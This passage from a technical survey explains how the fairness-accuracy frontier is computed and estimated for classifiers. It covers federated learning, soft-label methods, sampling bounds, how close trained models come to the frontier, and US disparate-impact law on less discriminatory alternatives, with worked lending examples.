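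Another test varied the share of women at one of two equally large institutions. When both institutions had the population's share of 33%, all 0.034 bits of disparity were unique. When that institution had only 10% women, global disparity was still 0.034 bits, but all of it was redundant, and there were another 0.026 bits of masked disparity. The networks' accuracy stayed between 86% and 88%. Accuracy and global disparity alone would therefore not have revealed the change, which determines whether a local remedy can help. Tests with ten institutions showed the same pattern.

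### Upper bounds without features

Like the marginals-only frontier, this frontier is only an upper bound on performance. The program leaves out the features, so there may be no federated method that reaches the frontier, although Hamman and Dutta describe it as the best performance that any such method can attain. For equalized odds, the minimum error is again zero whatever the caps, because perfect prediction satisfies equalized odds within each institution and across all of them.

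To tighten the bound, Hamman and Dutta suggest starting from a trained classifier and allowing only rates inside its post-processing parallelograms. They applied this restriction to their Adult frontier, so the frontier shows only how much can be achieved by adjusting one model's yes-or-no answers, and a better model could exceed it. They describe one parallelogram for each group. If the post-processing rule may differ between banks, each group needs a separate parallelogram at each bank, because the model's error rates can differ from bank to bank.

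### A linear program for equalized odds

*The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a region of this kind for every group at every institution, and allows more than two classes. The unknowns are the shares of people in each class whom the classifier labels correctly, for each group at each institution. With two classes, these are the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate. Accuracy is a weighted sum of these shares.

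The local rule limits the difference between the two groups' rates at each institution. The global rule limits the difference between their average rates across all institutions, with each group's average weighted by where its members are. Two groups can therefore have equal rates at every institution but unequal rates overall. With more than two classes, this version of equalized odds compares only how often people receive the correct prediction, not which wrong predictions they receive.

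The optimisation accounts for the features through the region under the ROC surface, which generalises the region under an ROC curve. Each point on the surface comes from multiplying the probability of each class by a weight and predicting the class with the largest product. Varying the weights traces the whole surface. Duan and colleagues prove that the region below it is convex and contains the rates of every possible classifier. Maximising accuracy over this region under the two fairness rules is therefore a convex program, and its optimal value is an upper bound on achievable accuracy. The region also contains some rates that may be impossible for any classifier to achieve, such as those for being wrong about everybody, but the bound is exact if the solution is not among them.

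The time needed to compute the surface grows exponentially with the number of classes. Duan and colleagues replace the region with a simplex, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a triangle. One corner is the most accurate classifier, and each of the others is a rule that gives everyone the same answer. The problem is then a linear program.

The simplex lies inside the true region because every corner is a classifier that the institutions could use, and choosing among these classifiers at random can produce any other point in the simplex. The linear program's solution is therefore always achievable, apart from estimation error, but a better one may exist. Duan and colleagues present their framework as finding the minimum loss of accuracy, but the convex program gives a lower bound on that minimum and the linear program gives an upper bound.

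The linear program's error can be well above the true minimum. Suppose two banks each serve a copy of the 100 applicants and know only each applicant's group and the existing model's yes or no. Using the same solution at both banks then satisfies equalized odds within and across them, and the minimum error is 30%, as before. But the most accurate classifier refuses everyone in group 0, so two corners of that group's triangle coincide and only random decisions remain. The linear program's best solution is to refuse all applicants, with an error of 38%. If the banks can also use the stricter cutoff from the post-processing example, the linear program's error is 26.4% and the true minimum is 25.2%.

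The institutions first train a shared model with FedAvg. Each one then counts how often every combination of group, label and prediction occurs and sends the counts to the server. The server solves the linear program and returns the target rates, from which each institution calculates how often to follow the model and how often to give a fixed answer instead. A hospital using this method would sometimes assign a diagnosis at random, regardless of the patient's scan.

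Duan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, with a permitted gap of one point for each rule in force. For Adult, with demographic parity, they put people with and without a doctorate in separate institutions. A dataset on public health insurance, with equal opportunity, had one institution for each of the 50 US states. The third contained images of skin lesions in four diagnostic classes, divided by the patients' age, with equalized odds. Local gaps are averages over institutions, and all gaps are in percentage points:

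| Dataset | Rule in force | Accuracy | Local gap | Global gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 84.5% | 28.7 | 22.6 |
| | Local | 81.0% | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| | Global | 81.0% | 15.5 | 0.3 |
| | Both | 81.0% | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Health insurance | None | 77.8% | 10.3 | 6.2 |
| | Local | 76.5% | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| | Global | 76.6% | 16.3 | 0.1 |
| | Both | 76.4% | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Skin lesions | None | 75.4% | 42.1 | 19.8 |
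| | Local | 69.5% | 11.6 | 16.1 |
| | Global | 74.9% | 24.1 | 4.8 |
| | Both | 69.4% | 11.3 | 5.6 |

Requiring fairness both within each institution (the local rule) and across institutions (the global rule) lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on Adult, 1.4 on health insurance and 6.0 on skin lesions. Adding the global rule to the local one reduced it by at most 0.1 points on any dataset. On health insurance, the global rule alone made the average local gap wider than having no rule. The skin lesion model missed its fairness targets by a wide margin because the institutions chose the adjustments on one set of patients and the researchers measured the gaps on another.

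On Adult, four competing methods reached accuracies of 77.0% to 79.7%. One of them had a smaller local gap, 3.1 points, with an accuracy of 78.4%. The linear program also trained faster, needing about 10 rounds of communication and 18.8 seconds on Adult, compared with 15 rounds and 27.9 seconds for the fastest competitor. On health insurance it took 228 seconds, compared with 485.

Duan and colleagues also varied the share of women at the five institutions with skin images. They limited the local gap to 5 points and tightened the global limit from 30 points to 5. Accuracy stayed at 73.6% when every institution had 40% women, but fell from 71.9% to 70.1% when the share ranged from 10% to 90% across institutions. This fits Hamman and Dutta's result for demographic parity, that local fairness leads to global fairness when institutions serve the same mix of people.

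Even totals can reveal something about individuals, so the researchers added random noise to the counts before the institutions sent them. On Adult, the strongest privacy setting raised the local gap from 1.9 to 7.6 points and the global gap from 1.5 to 7.2, while accuracy hardly changed.

### Cutoffs for each group at each institution

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoGoFair*, take a second route, which avoids approximating the region. They extend the group-specific cutoffs derived earlier from a penalty on unfairness. For demographic parity, charge λ for each unit of the global gap and μₛ for each unit of the gap at institution s. Let wₐ be group a's share of the whole population, and wₐₛ the share of the population that belongs to group a and uses institution s. The best rule at institution s is then

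group 1: approve if η > 1/2 + λ/(2w₁) + μₛ/(2w₁ₛ)

group 0: approve if η > 1/2 − λ/(2w₀) − μₛ/(2w₀ₛ)

where η is the person's soft label. All institutions share λ, while μₛ belongs to one institution and is negative if group 0 would otherwise have the higher rate there. A local charge moves the cutoff furthest for groups with few members at the institution. If 5% of the population belongs to group 0 and uses institution s, a charge of 0.02 lowers that group's cutoff there by 20 points.

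The right values of λ and μₛ solve a convex problem, which the institutions can solve together without sharing records. The server proposes a value of λ, each institution finds its own best μₛ and reports how changing λ would affect its result, and the server then adjusts λ. In the experiments, this process converged within 10 rounds. The proof assumes that soft labels vary continuously, which is not true of the two banks in the worked example because every soft label there is 0 or 1.

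*LoGoFair* includes a test on Adult with five institutions that had very different mixes of women and men, and a permitted gap of one point for each rule in force. Here the local gap is the largest at any institution:

| Rule in force | Accuracy | Largest local gap | Global gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 19.2 points | 17.6 points |
| Local | 82.5% | 3.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Global | 82.2% | 8.9 points | 1.8 points |
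| Both | 82.1% | 4.9 points | 2.0 points |

When the institutions had nearly the same mix, the global rule alone reduced the largest local gap to 3.7 points.

Some of the same researchers later extended the approach to more than two classes in *FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025). They argue that Duan and colleagues' linear program doesn't reach the best possible balance of accuracy and fairness, and they compared it with their own post-processing method. On Adult, with both rules in force, their method was 82.7% accurate, with a global gap of 1.3 points and a largest local gap of 2.7. The linear program was 81.1% accurate, with gaps of 2.6 and 5.9. A simplex that leaves out good classifiers could explain this, but so could differences in how the two methods estimate their inputs. When the researchers divided Adult so that the link between sex and income varied across institutions,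 the accuracy advantage shrank to 0.3 points, but the newer method still had smaller gaps.

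## How can the frontier be estimated from a finite dataset?

The earlier calculations used known probabilities. A real lender has only records of past applicants, and if it solves the feature-constrained program on those records, the estimated frontier tends to look better than the true one. This is because solving it selects the decisions that work best on the sample, and some of them work only by chance.

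### How the program fits noise

Suppose the lender knows each applicant's group and the last few digits of their phone number. The digits don't help predict repayment, so refusing everyone is still the best rule at every permitted gap, and the true frontier is flat at an error of 38%.

The lender sorts its records into cells, one for each combination of group and digits, and uses the share of repayers in a cell as the soft label of everyone in it. If the cells in group 1 contain two people each, both people repaid in a quarter of them, and the program treats those digits as a guarantee of repayment. For a very large sample with the same number of people in every cell, the program reports these errors:

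| People per cell | No fairness rule | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 12% |
| 2 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 10 | 30.6% | 34.5% |
| 100 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| True value | 38% | 38% |

With one person per cell, the digits seem to determine every label, and the program gives the same answers as the marginals-only program. More records don't help if the lender uses them to make more cells, because the bias depends on the number of people in each cell. Estimates of the accuracy lost to parity are also unreliable. The true loss for this lender is zero, but the program's estimate is 12 points with one person per cell, zero with two and about 4 with ten.

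For a classifier chosen in advance, the error on a sample equals the true error on average. The lowest error among many classifiers is too low on average, because the search tends to select classifiers that did well on that sample by chance. Testing the selected classifier on new applicants removes this bias, but it measures only that classifier and so gives a lower bound on the best accuracy. Larger cells also reduce the bias, but they discard information that may be useful. Lazri and colleagues judged the real Adult records sufficient for only 48 cells.

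### Estimating the frontier from soft labels

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, by Sharma and colleagues, describes a method that needs only each person's soft label and group. Similar methods are already used when there is no fairness rule. If a person's soft label is c, the best decision about that person is wrong with probability min(c, 1 − c), and the average of this over the sample estimates the Bayes error. A fairness rule moves the cutoffs away from 1/2 by amounts that depend on the population and must also be estimated.

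The method works as follows:

1. Divide the people into two separate sets. For a given λ, use the first set to estimate the group shares (for equal opportunity, the shares of repayers in each group) and calculate the group-specific cutoffs from them.
2. Use the second set to estimate the error and the fairness gap at those cutoffs.
3. Adjust λ and repeat until the gap is as small as required.

The estimated error is

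average soft label + (1/N) Σ (1 − 2cᵢ)

where N is the number of people in the second set and the sum runs over those above their group's cutoff. The average soft label is the error from refusing everyone, and the sum adds the effect of each approval. A group's true positive rate is the sum of the soft labels above its cutoff, divided by the sum for the whole group.

The third step uses bisection, which tries the middle of the possible range for λ and then discards half of the range. Take the earlier example in which soft labels are uniform between 0 and 0.4 in group 0 and between 0.3 and 0.7 in group 1. For demographic parity, λ lies between 0 and 0.6:

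| λ | Selection rate, group 0 | Selection rate, group 1 | Gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 0% | −68.8 points | 51.1% |
| 0.15 | 21.9% | 18.8% | −3.1 points | 36.9% |
| 0.075 | 0% | 34.4% | 34.4 points | 32.6% |
| 0.1125 | 10.2% | 26.6% | 16.4 points | 34.3% |
| 0.1313 | 16.0% | 22.7% | 6.6 points | 35.5% |
| 0.1406 | 18.9% | 20.7% | 1.8 points | 36.1% |

λ is too small when the gap is positive and too large when it is negative. The search is approaching the exact solution, λ = 0.144 with an error of 36.4%. The rows with a positive gap are points on the frontier, so one search also gives part of the curve. The paper's pseudocode reverses the update rule, which contradicts its own lemma that the gap shrinks as λ grows.

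Bisection needs soft labels that take many closely spaced values. For the lender with four feature combinations, the gap jumps from 12 to −50 points as λ passes 0.323, so the search never finds parity.

### How many soft labels are enough

Sharma and colleagues prove that, when the soft labels are correct, the estimates of the cutoffs, error and gap approach the true values as the sample grows. These estimates are biased in a finite sample because the cutoffs depend on estimated group shares. The bounds on this bias are proportional to λ and shrink with the square root of the first set's size. Stricter fairness rules need a larger λ, so the guarantees are weakest at the fair end of the frontier. The bounds for the error and the gap also grow with the density of soft labels, since a small error in a cutoff changes more decisions when many people are close to it.

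For demographic parity, the estimated cutoff for group a is within ε of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the first set is not tiny and contains more than

λ² ln(4/δ) / (2ε²wₐ⁴)

people, where wₐ is the group's share of the population. In the uniform example, placing group 0's cutoff within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 17,700 people. At the same λ, a group half as large would need 16 times as many. These are worst-case figures, and a normal approximation suggests that about 1,900 people would do for group 0.

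The guarantee for the error is looser still. It requires at least 18 ln(6/δ)/ε² people in the second set, which is about 862,000 for one percentage point at 95% confidence. With 25,000 people, the guarantee is only to within 5.9 points, although the ordinary standard error would be below one point. The theorems also cover only values of λ fixed in advance. In bisection, each λ depends on the previous estimates, and the paper leaves a guarantee for that case to future work.

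### Where the soft labels come from

Soft labels cannot be observed, so they have to be estimated. If a lender estimates them from cells of ten people, using them in this method reintroduces the noise from the phone-number example. A model's estimates can also be systematically wrong. In group 1 of the four-combination example, the true soft labels are 0.8 and 0.2 and the Bayes error is 20%. An overconfident model that outputs 0.95 and 0.05 lowers the estimated Bayes error to 5%, while one that outputs 0.5 for everybody raises it to 50%. The second model is calibrated, since half of the group repays, but it ignores useful features.

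The experiments used three sources of soft labels. For synthetic data, with 100 features drawn from normal distributions, the researchers could calculate the labels exactly. They generated 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples. For CIFAR-10H, about 50 people labelled each photograph, and the share who chose a class served as its soft label. CIFAR-10H has no social groups, so the researchers used one division of the classes, such as animals and artefacts, as the label and another as the group. For the Adult dataset, they took noisy soft labels from a logistic regression.

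Averaged over five runs, the estimated frontier had a lower error at the same fairness gap than each of three methods that train or adjust real classifiers, including OxonFair. This held on every dataset, for both demographic parity and equal opportunity. The estimate also varied less between runs than the three methods did.

The synthetic test is the strongest of the three because its soft labels are correct. On the photographs, 50 annotators are still a small sample. If opinion on an image is evenly split, the estimated error averages 44.4% instead of 50%, though the bias is much smaller for images that most people agree on. On Adult, one would expect a frontier below every trained classifier whether the estimate is correct or the logistic regression is overconfident, so the comparison can't be used to distinguish the two.

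### Matching the groups' soft labels

*Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor, 2024) starts from a broader problem. A lender may want to replace its features with a fair representation, the kind of transformed features that Zhao and Gordon studied, and let other people build classifiers on it. The paper measures unfairness by the total variation distance between the groups' representations. No classifier that uses the representation can have a selection-rate gap larger than this distance.

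Finding the best representation usually means training a complicated neural network. Kozdoba and his co-authors prove two results that make this unnecessary for computing the frontier alone. The first is that, as with classifiers, one can treat people in the same group with the same soft label as identical. The second is that at least one best representation is "invertible", meaning that each of its values comes from at most one soft label in group 0 and at most one in group 1.

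The lender can therefore sort soft labels into bins, pair each bin from one group with each bin from the other, and create a few possible values for each pair. The paper uses five, so 20 bins per group give 2,000 values, however many features or people the data contain. The unknowns are the probabilities of sending each bin to each value. These probabilities must add up to 1 for each bin, and the fairness limit is linear in them.

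At exact fairness, the solution matches equal shares of the two groups, so it is again a joint distribution with fixed marginals. For the lender with four feature combinations, the best matching is:

| Share of each group | Soft label, group 0 | Soft label, group 1 | Combined soft label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0.368 | 0.8 | 0.627 | Approve |
| 12% | 0.097 | 0.8 | 0.519 | Approve |
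| 50% | 0.097 | 0.2 | 0.159 | Refuse |

The combined soft label is 0.4 times group 0's soft label plus 0.6 times group 1's. The expected error is 0.38 × 0.373 + 0.12 × 0.481 + 0.50 × 0.159 = 27.9%, which matches the linear program's minimum for demographic parity.

This agreement is general, because Kozdoba and colleagues prove that the frontier for representations is identical to the frontier for classifiers under demographic parity when performance means accuracy. A linear program over the bins would be simpler in that case, but their formulation also handles other measures of performance, such as log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities.

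The resulting optimisation is harder because the objective is concave, so a solver that improves its answer in small steps can stop at a poor one. The reported accuracy would then be too low, and the curve would no longer be an upper bound. The researchers saw no sign of this in their results, and they note that slower branch-and-bound methods could guarantee the best answer.

In the experiments, boosted decision trees, trained separately for each group and then calibrated, estimated the soft labels. On a health dataset and two census income datasets, the computed frontier was at least as accurate as five methods for learning fair representations at almost all levels of unfairness. No method could beat an exact upper bound except by chance on test data, so the computed frontier is better read as an estimate of that bound.

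Sharma and colleagues included this method in their experiments and gave it the same soft labels as their own method. Under demographic parity, it reported an even lower error than theirs in almost all cases, with more variation between runs. They attribute this to the method optimising a proxy that lies below the true frontier, but that is hard to reconcile with the proof that the two frontiers are identical. A solver that stopped at a suboptimal solution wouldn't explain the result either, because it would report too high an error. Binning and sampling noise are more likely causes.

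### One model for the whole curve

A lender might care more about what a particular type of model can achieve than about what any classifier could. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) estimates the smallest fairness gap possible at each level of accuracy for models such as neural networks, and puts a confidence interval around each estimate.

The usual way to trace such a curve is to train many networks, each with a different penalty on unfairness. Taufiq and his co-authors instead train one network that takes the size of the penalty as an extra input. The penalty varies at random during training, so the network learns to work with the full range of values. Afterwards the lender can change the penalty to get a different classifier without more training. In the experiments, training this one network took about 105 minutes, while training each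 of 40 separate networks took about 100 minutes.

An example with defendants scored by COMPAS shows why intervals are needed. The same model produced visibly different curves on two test samples. For accuracies between 62% and 66%, one curve looked clearly worse, although the samples differed only in which people they included.

The intervals come from a calibration set that the lender keeps out of training. Suppose it contains 1,000 applicants, 400 of them in group 0, and that at one setting of the penalty the network behaves like the existing model, with 76% accuracy and a selection-rate gap of 12 points. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one, gives two statements that hold together with 95% confidence:

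- the network's true accuracy is at least 71.7%
- its true gap is at most 25.6 points

The limit on the gap is loose because the calculation pairs each member of group 0 with a member of group 1 and so uses only 400 pairs. The network meets both limits, so some model with an accuracy of at least 71.7% has a gap of at most 25.6 points. This upper end of the interval is valid even if the training went badly, but it can be far too high. For example, the lender with four feature combinations can reach exact parity at an accuracy of 72.1%. With 100,000 applicants in the same proportions, the limits would be 75.6% for accuracy and 13.4 points for the gap.

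The lower end is harder to establish, because a better network might have a smaller gap. Taufiq and colleagues subtract Δ, the unknown difference between the network's gap and the smallest possible gap at the same accuracy. They prove that Δ shrinks as the training data grow, but the proof assumes that training finds the best model for those data. In practice, they train a few ordinary networks and set Δ to the largest amount by which any of them improves on the original. With two such networks, this changed only 2 of the 12 curves. Across their experiments, each competing method fell below the lower end at most 3% of the time on average. This supports the choice of Δ, but all the methods could share the same weakness.

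The guarantees also apply to only one penalty setting at a time. A lender that uses the calibration results to pick the most favourable setting can't claim 95% confidence without a further correction.

### How far a fitted model falls short

A frontier computed from a sample tends to be too optimistic, and a model fitted to the same sample will usually do worse than the true frontier on new people. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025; revised October 2026) calculates this shortfall for linear regression, where a single group-blind formula predicts a number for everyone. Error is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, and fairness means equal errors in the two groups.

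The designer chooses a weight ω for group 1's error and 1 − ω for group 0's, and looks for the formula that minimises the weighted sum. Each ω gives a different point on the frontier, provided that each group has a lower error than the other group under its own best formula.

A case with one feature shows what estimation does. Let the best slope be 1 for group 0 and 2 for group 1, let the feature's mean square be 1 in both groups, and weight the groups equally. The target is then a slope of 1.5. Suppose the sample gives 1.6 instead:

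| Slope | Added error, group 0 | Added error, group 1 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (target) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.6 (estimate) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

Each group's added error is the squared distance from its own best slope. The designer's weighted error rises by only 0.01, but group 0's error rises by 0.11 and group 1's falls by 0.09. This is because the weighted error changes with the square of the estimation mistake, while each group's error changes roughly in proportion to the mistake. Fallah and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions and with enough data, each group has close to an even chance of being better off than at the target. The two groups can't both be better off, because the target already minimises the weighted sum of their errors.

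How to fit the formula depends on what the designer knows. A lender, for example, may have application forms from everyone but repayment records for only a few borrowers. It then knows the features' covariances within each group, which describe how the features vary and move together. The method with the best worst-case performance is to fit a regression for each group and combine the two using these covariances. Its expected shortfall doesn't depend on how different the groups' best formulas are.

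If the lender has to estimate the covariances too, it should fit one weighted regression to all the data. No method improves on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The shortfall now includes an extra term proportional to the squared distance between the groups' best formulas. In the one-feature case, the target is an average of the slopes 1 and 2, weighted partly by the features' mean squares, and errors in those weights matter only because the slopes differ.

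### Dividing a sampling budget

These results also show whose records to collect. Suppose each record costs the same, the covariances are known, and the features in group a are uncorrelated with a common spread ρₐ. If σₐ is the standard deviation of the noise in the outcomes, the numbers of records should satisfy

n₁/n₀ = ωσ₁ρ₁ / ((1 − ω)σ₀ρ₀)

With a weight of 0.6 on group 1 and all else equal, a budget of 1,000 records should be split into 600 for group 1 and 400 for group 0. If outcomes in group 0 are twice as noisy, group 1 should get 429 and group 0 should get 571. Unknown covariances add to the shortfall, and this addition is smallest when the two samples are the same size, provided the features' distributions have similar tails. The more the groups' best formulas differ, the closer the split should be to equal.

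Simulations supported both rules. With known covariances, the best share of records from one group was about 71%, compared with a predicted 73%. With unknown covariances, the best share moved towards 50% as the groups' formulas grew further apart.

Equal sample sizes don't ensure equal increases in error. In a simulation with 15 features and 30 records per group, error rose more for the group with the more widely spread features. When the spreads were equal but one group had 50 records and the other 30, error rose by about the same amount for both, because both groups use the same formula.

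Fallah and colleagues also bound the distance between the fitted and true errors for every ω at once, so a designer can choose ω after seeing the whole fitted curve. For large samples, the bound shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes four times as many records from both groups. The bound includes a constant that depends on the unknown population, so it gives the rate at which the distance shrinks but can't be used directly as a margin of error. The researchers find similar patterns for logistic regression, but their results don't cover gaps in selection rates or true positive rates.

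### Bounds, estimates and intervals

The methods estimate different things, and each relies on a different assumption:

| Method | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Estimate of the frontier for all classifiers, which can be too high or too low | Soft labels are correct and vary finely |
| Kozdoba and colleagues | Approximate upper bound on accuracy | Soft labels are correct, bins are fine enough and the solver finds the best answer |
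| Taufiq and colleagues | Interval for the smallest gap at a given accuracy, within one type of model | Calibration data represent the population; the lower end also needs a good value for Δ |
| Fallah and colleagues | Achievable model, hence a lower bound on accuracy, with a limit on its expected shortfall | Outcomes follow a linear formula in each group |

A regulator who wants to show that a lender could be fairer can rely on the upper end of the interval, which needs only representative data that the lender kept out of training. Showing that no fairer model exists is harder. The two soft-label methods address this directly, but an overconfident model can make their limits too generous, and a model that misses useful information can make them too strict.

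## How close do trained models come to the frontier?

Wang and colleagues divide a trained model's unfairness into two parts. Aleatoric discrimination comes from the distribution of the data, and the frontier measures it because no classifier using the same features can do better. Epistemic discrimination comes from choices made in building the model, and the model's distance from the frontier measures it. A better training method can reduce the epistemic part, but only different data can reduce the aleatoric part.

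The split between aleatoric and epistemic discrimination depends on which features one takes as given. The existing model for the 100 applicants has an accuracy of 76%, and its true and false positive rates each differ by 10 points between the groups. If the lender sees only the group and the model's yes or no, no rule is more accurate at that gap, so all the unfairness is aleatoric. If the lender also sees the model's scores and can use the stricter cutoff from the post-processing example, applying that cutoff to everyone raises accuracy to 77.8%, the best possible with these scores at a gap of 10 points. The original model is then 1.8 points below the frontier, and that shortfall is epistemic. The applicants and the model are the same in both cases, so aleatoric discrimination is inherent in the recorded features and not necessarily in the people.

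### Five fairness methods on four datasets

Wang and colleagues estimated the frontier for equalized odds on four datasets:

| Dataset | Groups | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Women and men | Income above $50,000 |
| COMPAS | African-American and Caucasian defendants | Reoffending |
| German Credit | People under 25 and over 25 | Whether a loan was a good decision |
| HSLS, a study of US high school students | Four racial groups | Mathematics score, in five bands |

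They computed an upper bound with the algorithm described earlier and compared it with five fairness methods. Reduction builds fairness into training. The other four adjust a model after training, and include Hardt and colleagues' method and FairProjection, which changes the model's predicted probabilities.

In one test, Reduction and FairProjection started from a classifier close to the most accurate one possible. Their curves came close to the upper bound, so the true frontier must lie in the narrow space between the curves and the bound. This supports both the algorithm and the methods. In another test, all five methods started from an ordinary random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the best methods still came close to the bound. The paper describes the distances as small but shows them only in plots.

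Wang and colleagues conclude that developing new methods for such data brings diminishing returns. However, they trained the models on each entire dataset and drew the test sets from the same records. This treats the dataset as the whole population, which removes estimation error and leaves only the methods' shortcomings. A lender has to decide about new applicants. A method that comes close to the frontier for a known population can still miss its fairness target for them, as Chai and colleagues' results on Adult showed.

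The choice of features also limits the conclusion. For Adult, the researchers used only six features, including age in 12 bands and working hours in 14. Adult contains other details, such as occupation. A frontier that also used them would be at least as high, so the same models might be further below it.

The researchers call Adult, COMPAS and German Credit overused, and chose them because most fairness methods have code for them. Developers have had years to tune their methods to these datasets, so the small distances to the frontier may not hold on other datasets. The HSLS result is some evidence that they do, since researchers had only recently begun to use that dataset.

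### What happens when one group's data are missing

To see how poor data affect the frontier, Wang and colleagues randomly deleted feature values from Adult and COMPAS. They deleted each value with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70% for women or African-American defendants, and always 10% for men or Caucasian defendants. They replaced each missing value with the feature's most common value, then computed the frontier and trained models with Reduction. The frontier and Reduction's curve both fell as more data went missing for women or African-American defendants.

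To see why, suppose the lender with the 100 applicants loses the model's output for some people in group 0 and records "no", that group's most common output, in its place. Group 1's data stay complete.

| Outputs lost in group 0 | Least error, no fairness rule | Least error, equalized odds | Error in group 1 under equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 20% | 30.8% | 32% |
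| 50% | 20% | 34% | 40% |
| 70% | 20% | 35.6% | 44% |

Without a fairness rule, the missing data make no difference, because the lender refuses everyone in group 0 anyway. Under equalized odds, the lender has to make its decisions in group 1 as uninformative as those in group 0, so the missing data make predictions worse for group 1, even though its own data are complete.

Wang and colleagues describe fairness methods as much less effective when data are missing. The frontier also fell, so at least part of the lost accuracy was out of reach for any method that used the same filled-in data. Better data collection could recover that part. Some of the loss may also come from filling in the missing values, which is a modelling decision. A classifier that also knew which values were missing would have a frontier at least as high, because it could always ignore that information.

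### Newer methods and data

More recent experiments suggest that models have more room to improve on some kinds of data than on others. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) train a model once and let its owner choose the permitted gap in selection rates afterwards. Their method learns a transformation of the features and then applies group-specific cutoffs to the resulting soft labels.

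They chose the transformation using a theorem about the accuracy gained by relaxing a fairness rule. If a person's soft label is η, switching their decision from the less likely label to the more likely one increases the expected number of correct decisions by |2η − 1|. The total gain is the sum over everyone whose decision changes. In the earlier example with uniform soft labels, moving from exact parity to no rule changes the decisions for 26 of every 100 applicants: 8 in group 0, with an average gain of 0.28, and 18 in group 1, with an average gain of 0.12. This adds 4.4 correct decisions per 100 applicants, reducing the error from 36.4% to 32%.

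Sakata and Fukuchi infer that soft labels should cluster near the cutoffs for exact parity, where the gain per person is largest. This argument is incomplete because the gain is also the accuracy lost by moving to exact parity, so a larger gain is an improvement only if accuracy at exact parity doesn't fall. Transforming the features can't raise the frontier either, because it adds no information. If the method beats ordinary cutoffs, it must do so by estimating the soft labels better.

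The experiments covered Adult, COMPAS and two collections of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace. The table gives the area between each method's curve and the worst possible corner, where accuracy is low and the gap is wide, so larger areas are better.

| Method | CelebA | UTKFace | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.801 | 0.816 |
| FairBayes (cutoffs on ordinary soft labels) | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.785 | 0.760 |
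| YOTO (one network for every penalty, as in Taufiq and colleagues) | 0.607 | 0.748 | 0.649 | 0.644 |
| EPO (retrained for each setting) | 0.773 | 0.846 | 0.724 | 0.819 |
| FairBiNN (retrained for each setting) | 0.692 | 0.888 | 0.755 | 0.841 |

On Adult, the new method's advantage over ordinary cutoffs is only 0.016, while each method's results had a standard deviation of about 0.04 over five runs. This fits the finding that existing methods leave little room for improvement there. On CelebA, the advantage is 0.094 and the standard deviations are below 0.03, so ordinary cutoffs clearly fell short of the best achievable on those photographs. The new method may fall short too, since Sakata and Fukuchi compared only trained models and did not compute a frontier. The method doesn't yet handle equalized odds or more than two groups.

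Models trained only for accuracy can be much further from the frontier. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) retrained ordinary models thousands of times on the Adult dataset, census employment records from Alabama and mortgage records from New York. The runs differed only in random choices, such as which records to train on. The gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20 points from the best model to the worst, while accuracy varied by less than 5 points for almost every combination of dataset and model type.

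If two models are equally accurate and one has a wider gap, that one is not on the frontier. Many of the retrained models could therefore have been fairer without losing accuracy. This doesn't contradict the results of Wang and colleagues, because they tested methods designed to reduce the gap. Without such methods, training can leave the gap wider than it needs to be. The spread may be smaller in practice, because Hays and colleagues trained on samples of 3,000 records and lenders often have hundreds of thousands.

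### Less discriminatory alternatives

In the United States, a lawsuit can turn on whether a fairer model was available. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe the three steps of a disparate-impact claim about employment:

1. The claimant shows that a neutral-looking practice affects groups unequally.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business goal.
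3. The claimant shows that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same goal without undue hardship.

Here, the alternative is a model that is at least as accurate as the employer's and has a smaller gap. A model on the frontier has no such alternative.

Whether a rule counts as a less discriminatory alternative depends on the measure of fairness, which in these cases is usually the gap in selection rates. For the 100 applicants, the stricter cutoff improves accuracy without widening the larger of the two error-rate gaps, but it raises the selection-rate gap from 12 to 17 points, so it does not qualify. The lender could instead apply the stricter cutoff to everyone and then also approve 3 of the 8 people in group 0 whose scores fall between the two cutoffs. This rule does qualify, because it has the original accuracy of 76% and a gap of 9.5 points. However,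 it treats people with the same score differently depending on their group. If the lender may use only the score, no rule with an accuracy of 76% has a gap below 12 points. A frontier that assumes access to group membership can therefore include alternatives that a lender may not legally use.

Federal agencies are abandoning disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 directed them to remove it from guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then changed its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which reproduces the bureau's summary. HousingWire quotes the bureau's position that the act "does not authorize disparate-impact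 liability".

The courts may disagree. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announces that two organisations challenged the rule in a Massachusetts federal court on October 29. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such lawsuit.

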